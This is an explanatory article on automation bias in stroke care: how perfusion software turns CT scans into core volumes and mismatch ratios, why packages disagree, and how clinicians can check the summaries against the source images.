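# Automation bias in reading automated stroke imaging summaries

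## What the summaries are, who acts on them, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output of an automated system and discount available evidence that contradicts it. In acute stroke care, the system is usually a program that analyses a CT scan of the head and returns a summary within minutes, which may be a page of coloured maps, a few volumes in millilitres, a score, or an alert on a phone. Doctors use the summary to help decide whether a patient should get a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to pull the clot out, or a transfer to a larger hospital. The source data behind the summary are the raw CT images over time, the full perfusion maps, the curves of contrast passing through the vessels, and the graphs of how much the patient moved. Much of the argument about safety is about whether anyone looks at the source data before acting, and whether looking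 would have made a difference.

### Stroke and its treatment

An ischaemic stroke begins when a clot blocks an artery and cuts off blood to the part of the brain beyond it. Ischaemic strokes make up over 80% of all strokes in the United States and over 60% worldwide, according to the American Heart Association's current guidance, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026). Most of the rest are haemorrhages, or bleeds. A bleed can cause the same symptoms, and a clot-dissolving drug would make it worse, so every patient needs a scan before treatment.

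Tissue beyond a clot dies at different rates. Where blood flow has almost stopped, cells die quickly, and this dead tissue is the core. Around it lies the penumbra, which is short of blood but still alive because neighbouring arteries, the collaterals, supply a little. Perfusion software estimates the core as the region where blood flow is below 30% of that on the healthy side. It marks tissue as critically short of blood where Tmax, a measure of how late the contrast arrives, exceeds 6 seconds. The mismatch ratio is the volume of this poorly perfused tissue divided by the core volume, and a high ratio means that much of the tissue can still be saved.

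*RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke* (Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the range with two patients who had a clot in the same stretch of the middle cerebral artery, on opposite sides. In an 81-year-old woman whose plain CT looked normal, the software found a core of 3 mL within a poorly perfused region of 128 mL, a ratio of 42.7, so reopening the artery could save almost all of the affected tissue. In a 94-year-old man, the core was already 88 mL out of 136 mL, a ratio of 1.5, so most of the affected tissue was probably dead.

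Two treatments reopen blocked arteries. Hospitals without stroke specialists can give clot-dissolving drugs (alteplase or tenecteplase) through a vein. Thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a catheter, needs a specialist team and works only for a large vessel occlusion, a clot in an artery large enough for the catheter to reach. At most 10 to 15% of stroke patients are eligible for thrombectomy, but the benefit is large. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a figure of as few as three patients treated for one to benefit.

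Perfusion numbers matter more to treatment decisions as time since onset increases. Within 4.5 hours of onset, the guideline recommends giving the drug to eligible patients without waiting for perfusion imaging. Within 6 hours, it does not require perfusion software for thrombectomy either, because strict volume limits can exclude patients who would benefit. For patients who wake with symptoms, or who arrive 4.5 to 9 hours after they were last well, the guideline supports the drug if automated perfusion imaging shows tissue worth saving. It accepts such software as an aid to selection up to 24 hours. *CT perfusion-guided thrombolysis in the extended window* (Hao, Ryan and Ikramuddin, 2026) traces this expansion to the EXTEND, HOPE, TRACE III and OPTION trials.

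### Three scans and three kinds of software

A patient with a suspected stroke can have three CT scans in one visit. Non-contrast CT, the plain scan, shows bleeding and established infarction, though the signs of infarction are faint in the first hours. CT angiography, done after an injection of contrast, shows the arteries, including any blockage. In CT perfusion, the scanner repeatedly images the same slab of brain as contrast passes through, and software estimates blood flow from these images.

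Separate programs process each scan, though people often call them all "the AI". Perfusion quantification calculates maps, a core volume and a mismatch ratio from the CT perfusion series, and several steps in the calculation can go wrong. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared one such product, Rapid, as image-processing software for trained professionals.

Early-damage scoring uses the plain scan to produce an Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS), which divides the territory of the middle cerebral artery into ten regions. A normal scan scores 10, and each region with early damage lowers the score by one point. Human readers often disagree about the score, as *Predictors of functional outcome after endovascular thrombectomy* also notes, and this is part of the case for automating it. The FDA describes one product, Brainomix's e-ASPECTS, as computer-aided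 diagnosis that assists the clinician. The FDA database lists a competing product, Rapid ASPECTS, under a heading written for software that looks for cancer.

Triage software searches the CT angiogram for a large vessel occlusion and sends an alert if it detects a possible one, so that the scan moves to the front of the queue. The FDA describes Rapid LVO as triage and notification software to assist hospital networks and trained radiologists, and in July 2026 it cleared a newer product, Rapid Vessel Occlusion, in the same category (FDA, 2026). An alert is therefore a prompt to look at the scan. In a 2022 letter, the FDA reminded hospitals that the absence of an alert does not establish that the arteries are open.

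RapidAI (legally iSchemaView) sells all three kinds, so a statement such as "Rapid was right" means little unless the reader knows which program ran and on which scan.

### From the scanner to the phone

OSF HealthCare (2026), a non-profit group with 18 hospitals in Illinois and Michigan, announced in August 2026 that it would extend RapidAI's platform from a few sites to all its hospitals. Schlenker (2026) reported on the change in September for Bloomington's public radio station, in *OSF expands AI use to assess strokes*. In the story, which NPR Illinois also carried, Arun Talkad, the neurologist who directs OSF's stroke care, explained how the doctors use the software.

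When a patient arrives at one of the rural hospitals with a weak arm and slurred speech, the emergency physician examines the patient, calls a stroke alert and sends the patient to CT, ideally within 25 minutes of arrival. The scanner forwards the images to the software. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Imaging in Emergency Settings* (Ahmed, Aljohani and colleagues, 2025) reviews workflow studies in which processing took two to four minutes, although moving the data and connecting the systems caused further delays. The results then go to the hospital's image archive, where the radiologist works, and to the stroke team's phones. Talkad says the information may be on his phone before the patient is back in the room.

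The University of Kentucky's network works similarly but uses a different product. According to TechTarget's *How a cross-sector collab seeks to bridge rural healthcare's AI divide*, Viz.ai's software analyses CT angiograms from more than 50 rural facilities and sends suspicious ones straight to the university neurologists' phones. The neurologists look at the images, message or call the doctor at the bedside, and decide whether to transfer the patient.

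Several people can act at this point, often without a radiologist's report. The emergency physician can start the clot-dissolving drug, commonly on a neurologist's advice by video or telephone. The neurologist can recommend the drug or a transfer, and the thrombectomy specialist at the receiving hospital can accept the patient and call in a team. Local rules differ on who must agree. NPR Illinois reported that neurologists at OSF in many cases read the scans themselves without waiting for a radiologist.

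There is decent evidence that this is safe for part of the job. In trials that Prabhakaran and colleagues cite, stroke neurologists reading CT remotely agreed with a blinded panel 95.4% of the time on whether the scan showed a reason to withhold the drug. In observational data, fewer than 2% of readings differed from a neuroradiologist's in a clinically important way. Those studies tested whether neurologists can spot a bleed, a tumour or a clot in a bright artery, but not whether they can tell a sound perfusion map from a faulty one. Neurologists and emergency physicians now receive such maps at the same time as the radiologist.

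*How AI-Enabled Enterprise Imaging is Improving the Quality and Access* (Hall, 2026) reports Talkad's account that specialists covering outlying hospitals previously often had to give advice without seeing any images. The software therefore did not simply replace careful expert reading. A platform like OSF's lets the remote specialist see the scan and check the summary against it, but having a summary also makes checking feel less necessary.

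Talkad gives the example of a summary showing a stroke of 10 mL with 75 mL at risk. If the 75 mL is the whole poorly perfused region, the mismatch ratio is 7.5 and the difference is 65 mL. DEFUSE 3, one of the trials that established late thrombectomy, required a ratio above 1.8, a difference above 15 mL and a core below 70 mL. Two numbers on a phone are enough to apply the trial's perfusion criteria, and a tired neurologist might look no further. The workload makes this more likely, since OSF treated about 2,000 strokes last year and, by Talkad's estimate, the expansion roughly doubles the scans that its neurologists must review.

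How the product is described also matters. In the summary of its announcement, OSF HealthCare says the software can "determine" whether a patient needs a clot-busting drug or surgery. Later in the announcement, OSF says the software helps physicians decide, which is closer to what the FDA cleared.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It distinguishes two kinds of mistake this causes. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. For example, a patient moves during the perfusion scan, the software reports a large core that does not exist, and the team calls off a thrombectomy although the plain CT looks normal. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it. For example, the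 triage program sends no alert, nobody scrolls through the angiogram, and the blocked artery is found hours later. Unlike a wrong number, a missing alert gives the reader nothing to compare with the scan, and so no prompt to check it.

The concept comes from research on control rooms and cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) used process control to argue that automation leaves operators to watch a system and step in when it fails, but also leaves them badly prepared to do so. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the bias in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996) and then studied it in pilots. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) described both over-reliance on automation and its opposite, the neglect of automation that works.

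Effort seems to explain much of automation bias. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, and also when they already had a favourable view of AI. The participants were not doctors and no patients were at risk, so the result is only suggestive for stroke teams, but checking a summary against its source data is also extra work.

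The clearest sign of automation bias is a harmful switch, where someone first reaches a correct judgement, then sees wrong output and changes to the wrong answer. Hospitals seldom record the first judgement in ordinary practice, which makes the bias hard to measure there. A wrong decision after a wrong summary does not prove automation bias, because early strokes are hard to see and the doctor might have made the same mistake without the software.

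Relying on software that is usually right differs from automation bias and is often the better policy. Maegerlein and colleagues, in a single-hospital German study reviewed by Ahmed and colleagues, compared automated ASPECTS and two neuroradiologists against an expert consensus that also drew on later MRI. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the software scored 0.90 and the neuroradiologists 0.56 and 0.57. The gap was wider on scans taken one to four hours after onset, at 0.78 against 0.27 to 0.36. A doctor who overruled that program on instinct would probably have done harm. Yet field of view or image quality limited about a fifth of the scans, and checking the images is useful in those cases. Human and machine errors can add up or cancel out, as Talkad observes, but they can cancel only if the human has looked at the images.

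People also make mistakes by applying a correct number to the wrong clinical question. Suppose the software accurately measures a core of 85 mL in a patient four hours after onset, and the team refuses thrombectomy because DEFUSE 3 had a limit of 70 mL. DEFUSE 3 used that limit to select patients for a trial of late treatment, and later trials found benefit in patients with larger cores. For a patient with a blockage in the carotid or the main trunk of the middle cerebral artery, a clear deficit and no prior disability, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend thrombectomy within 6 hours at any ASPECTS from 3 to 10, with no perfusion volume needed. Checking the maps more closely would not reveal the team's error, because the measurement is correct. To avoid it, the team has to know the indications for treatment.

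These distinctions suggest counting reliance on a summary as excessive when the reader skipped an available check that was worth the time and would have changed the decision. Whether a check is available depends on the equipment as well as the reader. If a neurologist's phone shows only the summary page and there is no other way to see the scan, whoever set up the service is at fault.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on whether it delays treatment. Hall quotes Talkad's figure of 1.9 million brain cells lost per minute, with an hour of stroke equal to 3.6 years of normal ageing. A one-minute look at the source data therefore adds about three weeks of ageing if treatment waits for it, and none if it is done while a nurse prepares the drug. Any delay has to be weighed against the chance of wrongly refusing a patient one of the most effective treatments in medicine. Scrolling through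 an angiogram will nearly always be worthwhile, but sending the patient back for a second scan often will not.

The last condition refers to what the scan showed at the time, whatever happened to the patient afterwards. It also means that the standard applies to single decisions. Because the software is usually right, a doctor who never opens the source data can meet the standard for months. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors over-rely on the summaries therefore has to study the cases where a summary was wrong.

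## How the software turns a CT scan into a core volume and a mismatch ratio

A CT scanner measures only how strongly each point in the brain absorbs X-rays. Perfusion software uses those measurements to estimate blood flow and dead tissue in a series of steps, so an early error carries through to the final volumes. Morelli, Spallazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding CT Perfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke* that most products still calculate their maps with fixed equations and preset thresholds, not with a trained model, even though people often call this software AI.

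### From images to contrast curves

Practical Neurology's *RAPID Automated CT Perfusion in Clinical Practice* describes a typical scan. The patient receives 40 mL of contrast, and the scanner images an 8 cm slab of brain every one to three seconds for 60 to 70 seconds. This produces a series of brightness readings for each small block of tissue, or voxel. The software subtracts the voxel's brightness before the contrast arrived and treats the remainder as proportional to the concentration of contrast. Each voxel then has a curve that rises and falls as the contrast passes.

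A voxel's curve is only meaningful if the voxel covers the same piece of brain throughout the scan, so the software realigns the images to correct for head movement. iStroke, a Chinese product that Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Assessment of Perfusion Volumes by a New Automated Software*, does this before it identifies an artery, while Rapid selects the vessels first, according to Practical Neurology. If the correction fails, the maps can show a stroke that does not exist.

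The software also has to measure how much contrast was on its way to the tissue. It searches for voxels where contrast arrives early and passes in a tall, narrow peak, as it does in a large artery, and uses their curve as the arterial input. It then looks for a similar peak 3 to 12 seconds later, usually in a large vein at the back of the head. The arterial peak often looks too low, because brain arteries are so narrow that their voxels also contain some surrounding tissue. The large veins fill their voxels, so the software can use the venous peak to rescale the arterial one.

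If the arterial curve stayed at half its true height, every flow value would double. But the core volume would hardly change, because the software calculates it from the ratio of flow between the two sides of the brain, so the doubling cancels out. A curve with the wrong shape or timing causes larger errors.

### Recovering blood flow by deconvolution

The contrast in a voxel depends on how much the artery delivered and how long the tissue held on to it. Fieselmann, Kowarschik and colleagues (2011), in *Deconvolution-Based CT and MR Brain Perfusion Measurement*, derive the equation that links the two. In slightly simplified notation it is:

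C(t) = F · ρ · ∫ A(s) · R(t − s) ds

- C(t) is the concentration of contrast in the voxel at time t, taken from the scan.
- A(s) is the concentration in the artery at an earlier time s, also taken from the scan.
- R(t − s) is the fraction of the contrast arriving at time s that is still in the tissue at time t. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 as blood washes the contrast out.
- F is the blood flow, in millilitres per minute through 100 g of tissue.
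- ρ is the density of the tissue, which converts between weight and volume.
- The integral sign and ds mean that the contributions from all the earlier moments are added up.

Suppose the artery carried 10 units of contrast three seconds ago and 20 units one second ago, and that the tissue retains 30% of its contrast after three seconds and 80% after one. The sum is 3 + 16 = 19, which F and ρ then scale. This operation is called convolution. The software has to do the reverse, deconvolution, to calculate F and R from C and A.

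The software finds the product F · ρ · R as a single curve, K, and calculates the maps from it. Blood flow comes from the height of K and blood volume from the area under it. The area divided by the height gives the mean transit time, the average time blood spends in the tissue. Healthy grey matter has a blood volume of about 4 mL per 100 g and a flow of at least 50 mL per 100 g per minute, so blood crosses it in about five seconds.

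Tmax is the time at which K peaks. The software measures contrast in a large artery upstream of the voxel, so K stays near zero until the contrast has travelled the rest of the way. If it could measure the artery right next to the voxel, K would peak almost at once. Blood reaches the tissue beyond a clot by a detour through collaterals, so the peak comes late there. Morelli and colleagues stress that Tmax is not a pure arrival time, because the contrast also spreads out on the way and passes slowly through poorly supplied tissue, and both delay the peak further.

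Deconvolution is very sensitive to noise. When Fieselmann and colleagues solved the equation exactly for a real scan, K oscillated with growing amplitude and looked nothing like a washout curve. All packages therefore suppress the parts of the solution that noise affects most. The strength of this suppression is a design choice that affects the estimated flow. With weak suppression the curve still oscillates, and with strong suppression the flow comes out too low. This underestimate does not fully cancel between the two sides of the brain, because suppression flattens the tall, narrow curve of healthy tissue more than the low, wide curve of tissue behind a clot.

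Late arrival of the contrast can also cause errors. The simplest form of deconvolution assumes that the tissue curve closely follows the arterial one, so it gives a falsely low flow when the contrast is delayed. Rapid uses a circular form, which joins the end of the recording to its beginning and is much less sensitive to delay. MIStar, an Australian package, shifts the arterial curve in time to match the tissue and also models the spreading of the contrast. Bayesian methods, which some Olea and Vitrea products offer, estimate the most probable curve given the data and some assumptions about physiology. These methods are all reasonable, but they give different flows from the same scan.

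### From a flow map to a core volume

In grey matter, signalling between nerve cells fails when blood flow drops below 20 mL per 100 g per minute, and damage becomes irreversible below 8 to 10, according to Fieselmann and colleagues. Stroke software does not use these limits because CT does not measure absolute flow accurately enough (Zedde, Merlino and colleagues, 2026, *Computed Tomography Perfusion in Suspected Ischemic Stroke*). It instead divides the flow in each voxel by the flow in a region assumed to be normal, usually the matching part of the opposite hemisphere.

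The choice of reference can determine whether the software counts a voxel as dead. Suppose a voxel has a flow of 14. Against a reference of 50, it has 28% of normal flow, which is below the 30% threshold, so the software adds it to the core. Against a reference of 40, the same voxel has 35%, and the software leaves it out. A flow of 14 lies between the two absolute limits, where grey matter has stopped working but has not yet died, which is a physiological reason to leave the voxel out in both cases. An old infarct or a narrowed carotid artery on the supposedly healthy side can lower the reference, which makes the core look too small.

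Published descriptions of Rapid differ on the reference blood flow. Buoso and colleagues describe it as flow in the opposite hemisphere, the DEFUSE 3 trial report as flow in normal tissue, and Practical Neurology as the maximum flow. Taken literally, the last definition would produce a larger core than the others.

The software colours voxels below 30% of reference flow pink, to mark the core, and voxels with a Tmax above 6 seconds green, to mark delayed flow. It cleans up this map before measuring volumes. Rapid removes areas with extremely low flow because they are usually fluid rather than brain, though according to Practical Neurology this may occasionally remove a real infarct too. MIStar counts a voxel as core only if it lies inside the delayed region. The software then adds up the remaining core and delayed volumes. Dividing the delayed volume by the core volume gives the mismatch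 ratio, and subtracting the core volume from the delayed volume gives the mismatch volume, which serves as the estimate of the penumbra.

### The trial limits, applied to two patients

*Thrombectomy for Stroke at 6 to 16 Hours* (Albers, Marks and colleagues, 2018) reported the DEFUSE 3 trial. Patients needed a core below 70 mL, a mismatch ratio of at least 1.8 and a penumbra of at least 15 mL, all based on volumes measured by Rapid. They also needed a blocked internal carotid or proximal middle cerebral artery. After 90 days, 45% of the patients assigned to thrombectomy were living independently, compared with 17% of those who received only medical treatment.

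Buoso and colleagues show a 70-year-old with a core of 57 mL and a delayed region of 224 mL. The ratio is 3.9 and the penumbra is 167 mL, so the patient meets all three limits. The 94-year-old described earlier has a core of 88 mL and a delayed region of 136 mL. The penumbra of 48 mL is large enough, but the core is too large and the ratio is too low. Lowering the core threshold from 30% to 20% of normal flow reduces this patient's core to 74 mL and raises the ratio to 1.84, which passes. The core is still over the limit, by less than 5 mL.

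Small changes matter most near a limit. The first patient's scan would have qualified with a core of 69 mL but not 71 mL, even though at 71 mL the ratio would still be 3.2 and over 150 mL of brain would still be at risk. When the delayed region is smaller than 126 mL, the ratio becomes the stricter test, because at 126 mL a core of 70 mL gives a ratio of exactly 1.8. With a delayed region of 120 mL, for example, a scan passes with a core of 66 mL (a ratio of 1.82) but fails with 67 mL (1.79). When the core is very small, the ratio can change a lot without affecting whether the scan qualifies. In the 81-year-old described earlier, a core of 4 mL instead of 3 mL would have cut the ratio from 42.7 to 32, still far above the limit.

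The DAWN trial, which Nogueira and Jovin (2017) led, treated patients 6 to 24 hours after they were last well. It compared the core with symptom severity on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (0 to 42) and did not use the delayed region. Patients aged 80 or over needed a score of at least 10 and a core below 21 mL. Younger patients could have a core of up to 31 mL if they scored at least 10, or up to 51 mL if they scored at least 20. At 90 days, 49% of patients were independent with thrombectomy and 13% without. The 70-year-old's core of 57 mL would have been too large for DAWN but acceptable for DEFUSE 3.

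Neither trial provides much evidence about patients near the limits. The median core was about 10 mL in DEFUSE 3 and about 8 mL in DAWN, and three quarters of the DEFUSE 3 patients had a core below roughly 26 mL. The investigators set the 70 mL limit for recruitment without evidence that treatment stops working there. *Endovascular thrombectomy versus medical management on outcomes with infarct volumes* counts four later trials that found a benefit with larger cores, but these selected patients by ASPECTS, so they did not establish a new limit in millilitres either.

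### Where the thresholds came from

To find the level of blood flow that indicates dead tissue, researchers needed to know which tissue was already dead at the time of the scan. They used patients with a large vessel occlusion whose artery was reopened early and completely. Little more tissue should die after that, so the infarct on a later MRI approximates what had died before treatment. The researchers then looked for the flow threshold that best reproduced that infarct. For the delayed region, they needed patients whose blood flow never returned. Zedde and colleagues write that in those patients, a Tmax above 6 seconds gives a reasonable estimate of the final infarct.

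Whether tissue dies depends on how low its blood flow is and how long it stays low, but a perfusion scan measures only the flow. A voxel at 25% of normal flow may well be alive 40 minutes after onset and is probably dead after eight hours, but the software colours it pink as core in both cases because it is below the 30% threshold. Very early scans can therefore show a "ghost core" of tissue that later turns out to have survived. Morelli and colleagues suggest that a stricter flow threshold may work better at that stage, since researchers mostly validated the 30% threshold on later scans. The software can also leave dead tissue out of the core if a clot has partly dissolved and blood has returned, because the flow there then looks acceptable.

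A core volume is thus a probabilistic estimate, based on the finding that tissue with this little flow had usually died in the patients used to set the threshold. Cao and colleagues give an idea of the error in a single patient. They compared Rapid's core with the infarct on a later MRI in 228 patients whose arteries had been completely reopened. The final infarct was on average 22 mL larger than the core, and for 95% of patients the difference lay between about 25 mL smaller and 68 mL larger. Some of this difference is infarct growth, because the typical MRI took place more than two days after the CT. But growth cannot explain the patients whose infarct was smaller than the core. Among the 40 patients whose infarct eventually exceeded 70 mL, Rapid's median core had been only about 41 mL.

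### The same CT scan in different packages

Different packages disagree about the same scan, as you would expect when the numbers depend on so many choices. *Comparative analysis of core and perfusion lesion volumes* (Suomalainen, Martinez-Majander and colleagues, 2022), a Helsinki study, is the largest CT comparison among these studies. It included 1,606 patients with a suspected stroke and a usable Rapid result. The hospital had also sent many of the same scans to one or two of three other packages, which were not all in use during the same period. The team checked whether each package found a "target mismatch", using limits close to those of DEFUSE 3.

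| Package compared with Rapid | Patients | Average core difference | Range covering 95% of differences | Target mismatch verdict differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIStar | 1,222 | −2 mL | −26 to 22 mL | about 8% |
| OLEA | 596 | 2 mL | −33 to 38 mL | about 24% |
| Syngo.via | 349 | −12 mL | −116 to 92 mL | about 21% |

For an individual patient, the ranges matter more than the reassuring averages. Buoso's 70-year-old was 13 mL below the core limit, and a disagreement of that size is not unusual for any of the three packages. Nearly every time OLEA or Syngo.via disagreed with Rapid about whether there was a target mismatch, it reported one and Rapid did not. Some of these were false alarms, since 22% of the OLEA cases and 15% of the Syngo.via cases turned out not to be strokes.

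These percentages overstate how often a treatment decision would have changed. Most of the Helsinki patients had mild symptoms, the median Rapid core was zero, and only 17% had a thrombectomy. Because many cores were zero, the packages also look more alike on core volume than they would in patients with a large vessel occlusion.

In *Automated Perfusion Calculations vs. Visual Scoring of Collaterals and CBV-ASPECTS*, Psychogios, Sporns and colleagues (2020) ran scans from 215 thrombectomy patients at eight centres through four packages and excluded 33 because at least one package failed. In the remaining 182, the average core was 30 mL larger with syngo.via than with Rapid, 13 mL larger with VEOcore and 3 mL smaller with OLEA. They did not count how many patients' eligibility would change between packages, but an average difference of 30 mL is almost half of the DEFUSE 3 limit.

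Syngo.via differed from Rapid much more in this study than in Helsinki, and the settings may be part of the reason. The two teams used different versions, and the package can define core in more than one way. Thormann, Faltass and colleagues tested syngo.via with a limit on blood volume, with the same limit plus smoothing, and with the usual 30% limit on blood flow in *Comparison of CT-perfusion software packages and validation with true infarct core* (2025). A reader therefore needs to know the settings as well as the package's name to interpret its core volume.

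A large difference in measured volume does not always change whether a patient meets a criterion. Cao and colleagues compared Rapid with iStroke, which uses a neural network, in 326 patients who had undergone thrombectomy. The median core was 6 mL with Rapid and 20 mL with iStroke, but the two agreed in 309 patients on whether the mismatch ratio reached 1.8. Most patients had ratios far from that limit. Agreement was poorer on the other criteria. The published agreement scores imply that the packages disagreed on about 9 patients for the 70 mL core limit and about 35 for the 15 mL penumbra limit.

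DAWN and DEFUSE 3 used Rapid, which is a good reason to prefer it when applying those trials' limits, but doesn't make its core volume the correct one in these comparisons. In the study by Psychogios and colleagues, a neuroradiologist's visual score of the collaterals predicted disability at three months about as well as any package's core volume did.

### Why MRI results do not carry over

On MRI, software usually measures the core from the restricted movement of water in injured cells rather than from blood flow. By default, Rapid counts tissue as core when its diffusion coefficient is below 620 × 10⁻⁶ mm² per second, according to *Comparative validation of automated perfusion analysis software for ischemic penumbra estimation*. Agreement between packages on MRI is therefore weak evidence that they agree on CT. DEFUSE 3 selected 133 patients by CT perfusion and 49 by MRI, and applied the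 same 70 mL limit to both groups.

MRI packages can also disagree. *Automated MRI perfusion-diffusion mismatch estimation may be significantly different in individual patients* compared Rapid with Olea Sphere and reached the conclusion in its title. The delay threshold has also changed. The first DEFUSE study, in 2006, used MRI and counted tissue as poorly perfused after a delay of only 2 seconds, according to *The Application of Software “Rapid Processing of Perfusion and Diffusion”*.

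Estimating volumes by eye is not obviously better than using software. *Tissue Is the Issue* (Al Ahmed, Kennelly and colleagues, 2025) reviews a small MRI study in which doctors estimated infarct volumes by eye. Applying the DAWN criteria to their estimates led to the wrong thrombectomy decision in 19% of cases, with Rapid's volumes taken as correct.

### What the summary page leaves out

A page with two coloured maps, two volumes and a ratio typically omits:

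- a margin of error for the core, which can be tens of millilitres;
- the reference flow that the software used, and whether the tissue it came from was healthy;
- the arterial and venous curves and the motion graph, which Rapid shows on separate pages;
- the deconvolution method, the amount of noise suppression and the clean-up rules, parts of which manufacturers keep secret;
- how much tissue lies just above or below the thresholds, unless the reader opens the panels that repeat the calculation at other thresholds;
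- the time since the stroke began, and whether and when the artery will reopen;
- the patient's age and the severity of the symptoms, without which nobody can apply the DAWN criteria;
- any brain outside the scanned slab, and most small deep infarcts inside it. In one study that Zedde and colleagues cite, automated core and penumbra maps detected 56% of infarcts in the cortex, 25% of those at the back of the brain and 6% of those below the cortex.

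## How to check a summary against the scan, and what the check catches

Most of what the summary page leaves out is on other pages of the software's output or in the hospital's image archive. Buoso and colleagues give a six-step routine for reviewing it: the plain CT, the CT angiogram, the core, the delayed tissue, the mismatch and collaterals, and the image quality. They illustrate the routine with selected cases from their own hospital but did not measure how many errors it prevents. The argument for it therefore depends on how often each kind of failure occurs and whether a reader who looks can recognise it.

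Their text puts image quality last, but their flow chart puts it straight after the angiogram and before the volumes, which is better. If the patient moved or the scanner stopped too early, the core, the delayed volume and the ratio may all be wrong, and it is easier for a doctor to distrust a number before starting to plan around it. The plain CT and the angiogram should still come first. The plain CT shows whether the patient has a bleed, and neither scan depends on the perfusion software, so a doctor who starts with them has an independent opinion to compare with the summary.

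| Step | What to open | What a sound result looks like | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain CT | The whole head scan | No bleed; any dark, infarcted area lies within the core | An infarct that the core leaves out; an old scar |
| 2. CT angiogram | Arteries of the head and neck, both sides | A blocked artery that explains the symptoms; open neck arteries | No blockage to match the map; a narrowed carotid |
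| 3. Image quality | Motion graph; arterial and venous curves | Nearly flat motion lines; curves with a level start, one clear peak and a return towards the start | Spikes; jagged, low or cut-off curves |
| 4. Core | Blood flow and blood volume maps; core at other thresholds | Core inside the blocked artery's territory | Core in fluid or bone, or in the wrong territory; zero core beside a visible infarct |
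| 5. Delayed tissue | Tmax map at 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds | Bands of increasing delay nested inside one territory | Patchy or curved areas that cross territories; delay at 4 seconds only |
| 6. Mismatch and collaterals | The volumes behind the ratio; the share of severely delayed tissue | One stroke in one territory | Several strokes added together; a good ratio with poor collaterals |

### Plain CT: dead tissue that looks alive

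The software leaves dead tissue out of the core if blood has returned to it. The vessels there no longer regulate blood flow, and the flow may be normal or even high. Doctors call this luxury perfusion.

Zedde and colleagues describe a 62-year-old who woke unable to speak or move the right side of the body, 18 hours after last being well. The plain CT showed a clear infarct in the left temporal and parietal lobes. On the perfusion maps, blood flow and blood volume were low in the back of the infarct but looked normal in the front of the temporal lobe. The software therefore presented dead tissue in the front of the lobe as potentially salvageable. A second plain CT the next day showed the same infarct. Someone who had read only the summary might have expected a thrombectomy to save that tissue. They recommend reading the plain CT first and, if it shows an established infarct, trusting it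 over a reassuring perfusion map.

Signs of infarction take hours to appear on a plain CT, so a normal scan one hour after onset does not rule out an infarct core.

The plain CT also shows scars from old strokes, which can distort the estimated core as well as the reference flow. Zedde and colleagues advise leaving the scarred region out of the calculation.

### Angiogram: the artery that should explain the map

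Once the reader knows which artery is blocked, they should expect the perfusion map to show a problem in the tissue that artery supplies. An empty map does not mean that the arteries are open. *Utility of automated CT perfusion software in acute ischemic stroke* (Ashayeri Ahmadabad, Tran and colleagues, 2024) covered 562 patients in Edmonton whose angiograms showed a blockage. In 25 (4.4%), the Rapid software found no tissue with a Tmax above 6 seconds, and 15 of those 25 had a large vessel occlusion. The study excluded poor-quality scans and patients without Rapid results, so the miss rate in ordinary practice is probably higher. The researchers still recommend the maps as a screening tool where no neuroradiologist is available. One of the researchers holds equity in the company that makes Rapid.

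People also miss blockages on angiograms. Ashayeri Ahmadabad and colleagues cite a study in which local radiologists overlooked 7% of large vessel occlusions and 38% of blockages in medium-sized branches. Kellner and Urbach (2021), in *Machine Outputs Must Be Checked*, show the scan of a 50-year-old man with a blocked anterior cerebral artery. The blockage was difficult to see on a phone but obvious on the perfusion map. When the map shows a delay in one territory and the angiogram seems normal, the reader should re-examine the artery that supplies that territory.

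The angiogram should include the neck, because a narrowed carotid can reduce flow on the side of the brain that the software uses as its healthy reference. Zedde and colleagues describe a 78-year-old man with a blocked branch of the left middle cerebral artery, a nearly closed left carotid and a severely narrowed right carotid. His right hemisphere, which the software would use as the reference, also had reduced flow, and no validated correction exists for this. More rarely, the same problem occurs when a single anterior cerebral artery supplies both hemispheres, because one blockage then lowers flow on both sides.

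### Image quality: how often the scan fails

Kauw, Heit and colleagues (2020), in *Computed Tomography Perfusion Data for Acute Ischemic Stroke Evaluation Using Rapid Software*, reviewed 176 consecutive stroke patients and found that Rapid's processing had failed in 20 (11%). Their abstract gives a cause for only 15 of the 20 failures: movement in 11, streak artefacts in 2 and poor arrival of contrast in 2. Its percentages for these causes (73%, 13% and 13%) are shares of those 15.

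Chu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of time consumption and success rate*, also found an 11% failure rate (15 of 135 perfusion scans in Nanjing). They used different software and counted a scan as failed when its contrast curves were chaotic or incomplete, so the matching rate is partly luck. But movement was again the main cause, accounting for 12 of the 15 failures. Only 3 of 302 angiograms failed, because an angiogram takes seconds, while a perfusion scan needs the patient to keep still for much longer.

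Patients with severe strokes are more restless, and in Nanjing the median severity score was 17 for patients whose scans failed and 13 for those whose scans succeeded. Patients with severe strokes are also the most likely to need a decision about thrombectomy. Chu and colleagues suggest sedating patients who score above 11. That cut-off picked out 87% of the failed scans but also more than half of the successful ones, so many patients would receive a sedative for no benefit, and sedation would make them harder to examine.

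Movement is easy to recognise on the motion graph, which plots how far the head turned and shifted during the scan. Buoso and colleagues describe a 79-year-old man with paralysis of the right arm and leg whose graph had several sharp spikes. Rapid reported a core of 0 mL and no tissue delayed by more than 6 seconds, but 75 mL delayed by more than 4 seconds. They attribute the zeros to movement and warn that it can produce them even when the plain CT clearly shows dead tissue. They include no plain CT or MRI of this patient, so the size of his infarct is unknown. Even so, any reader who sees these zeros in a patient with such severe paralysis should open the motion graph.

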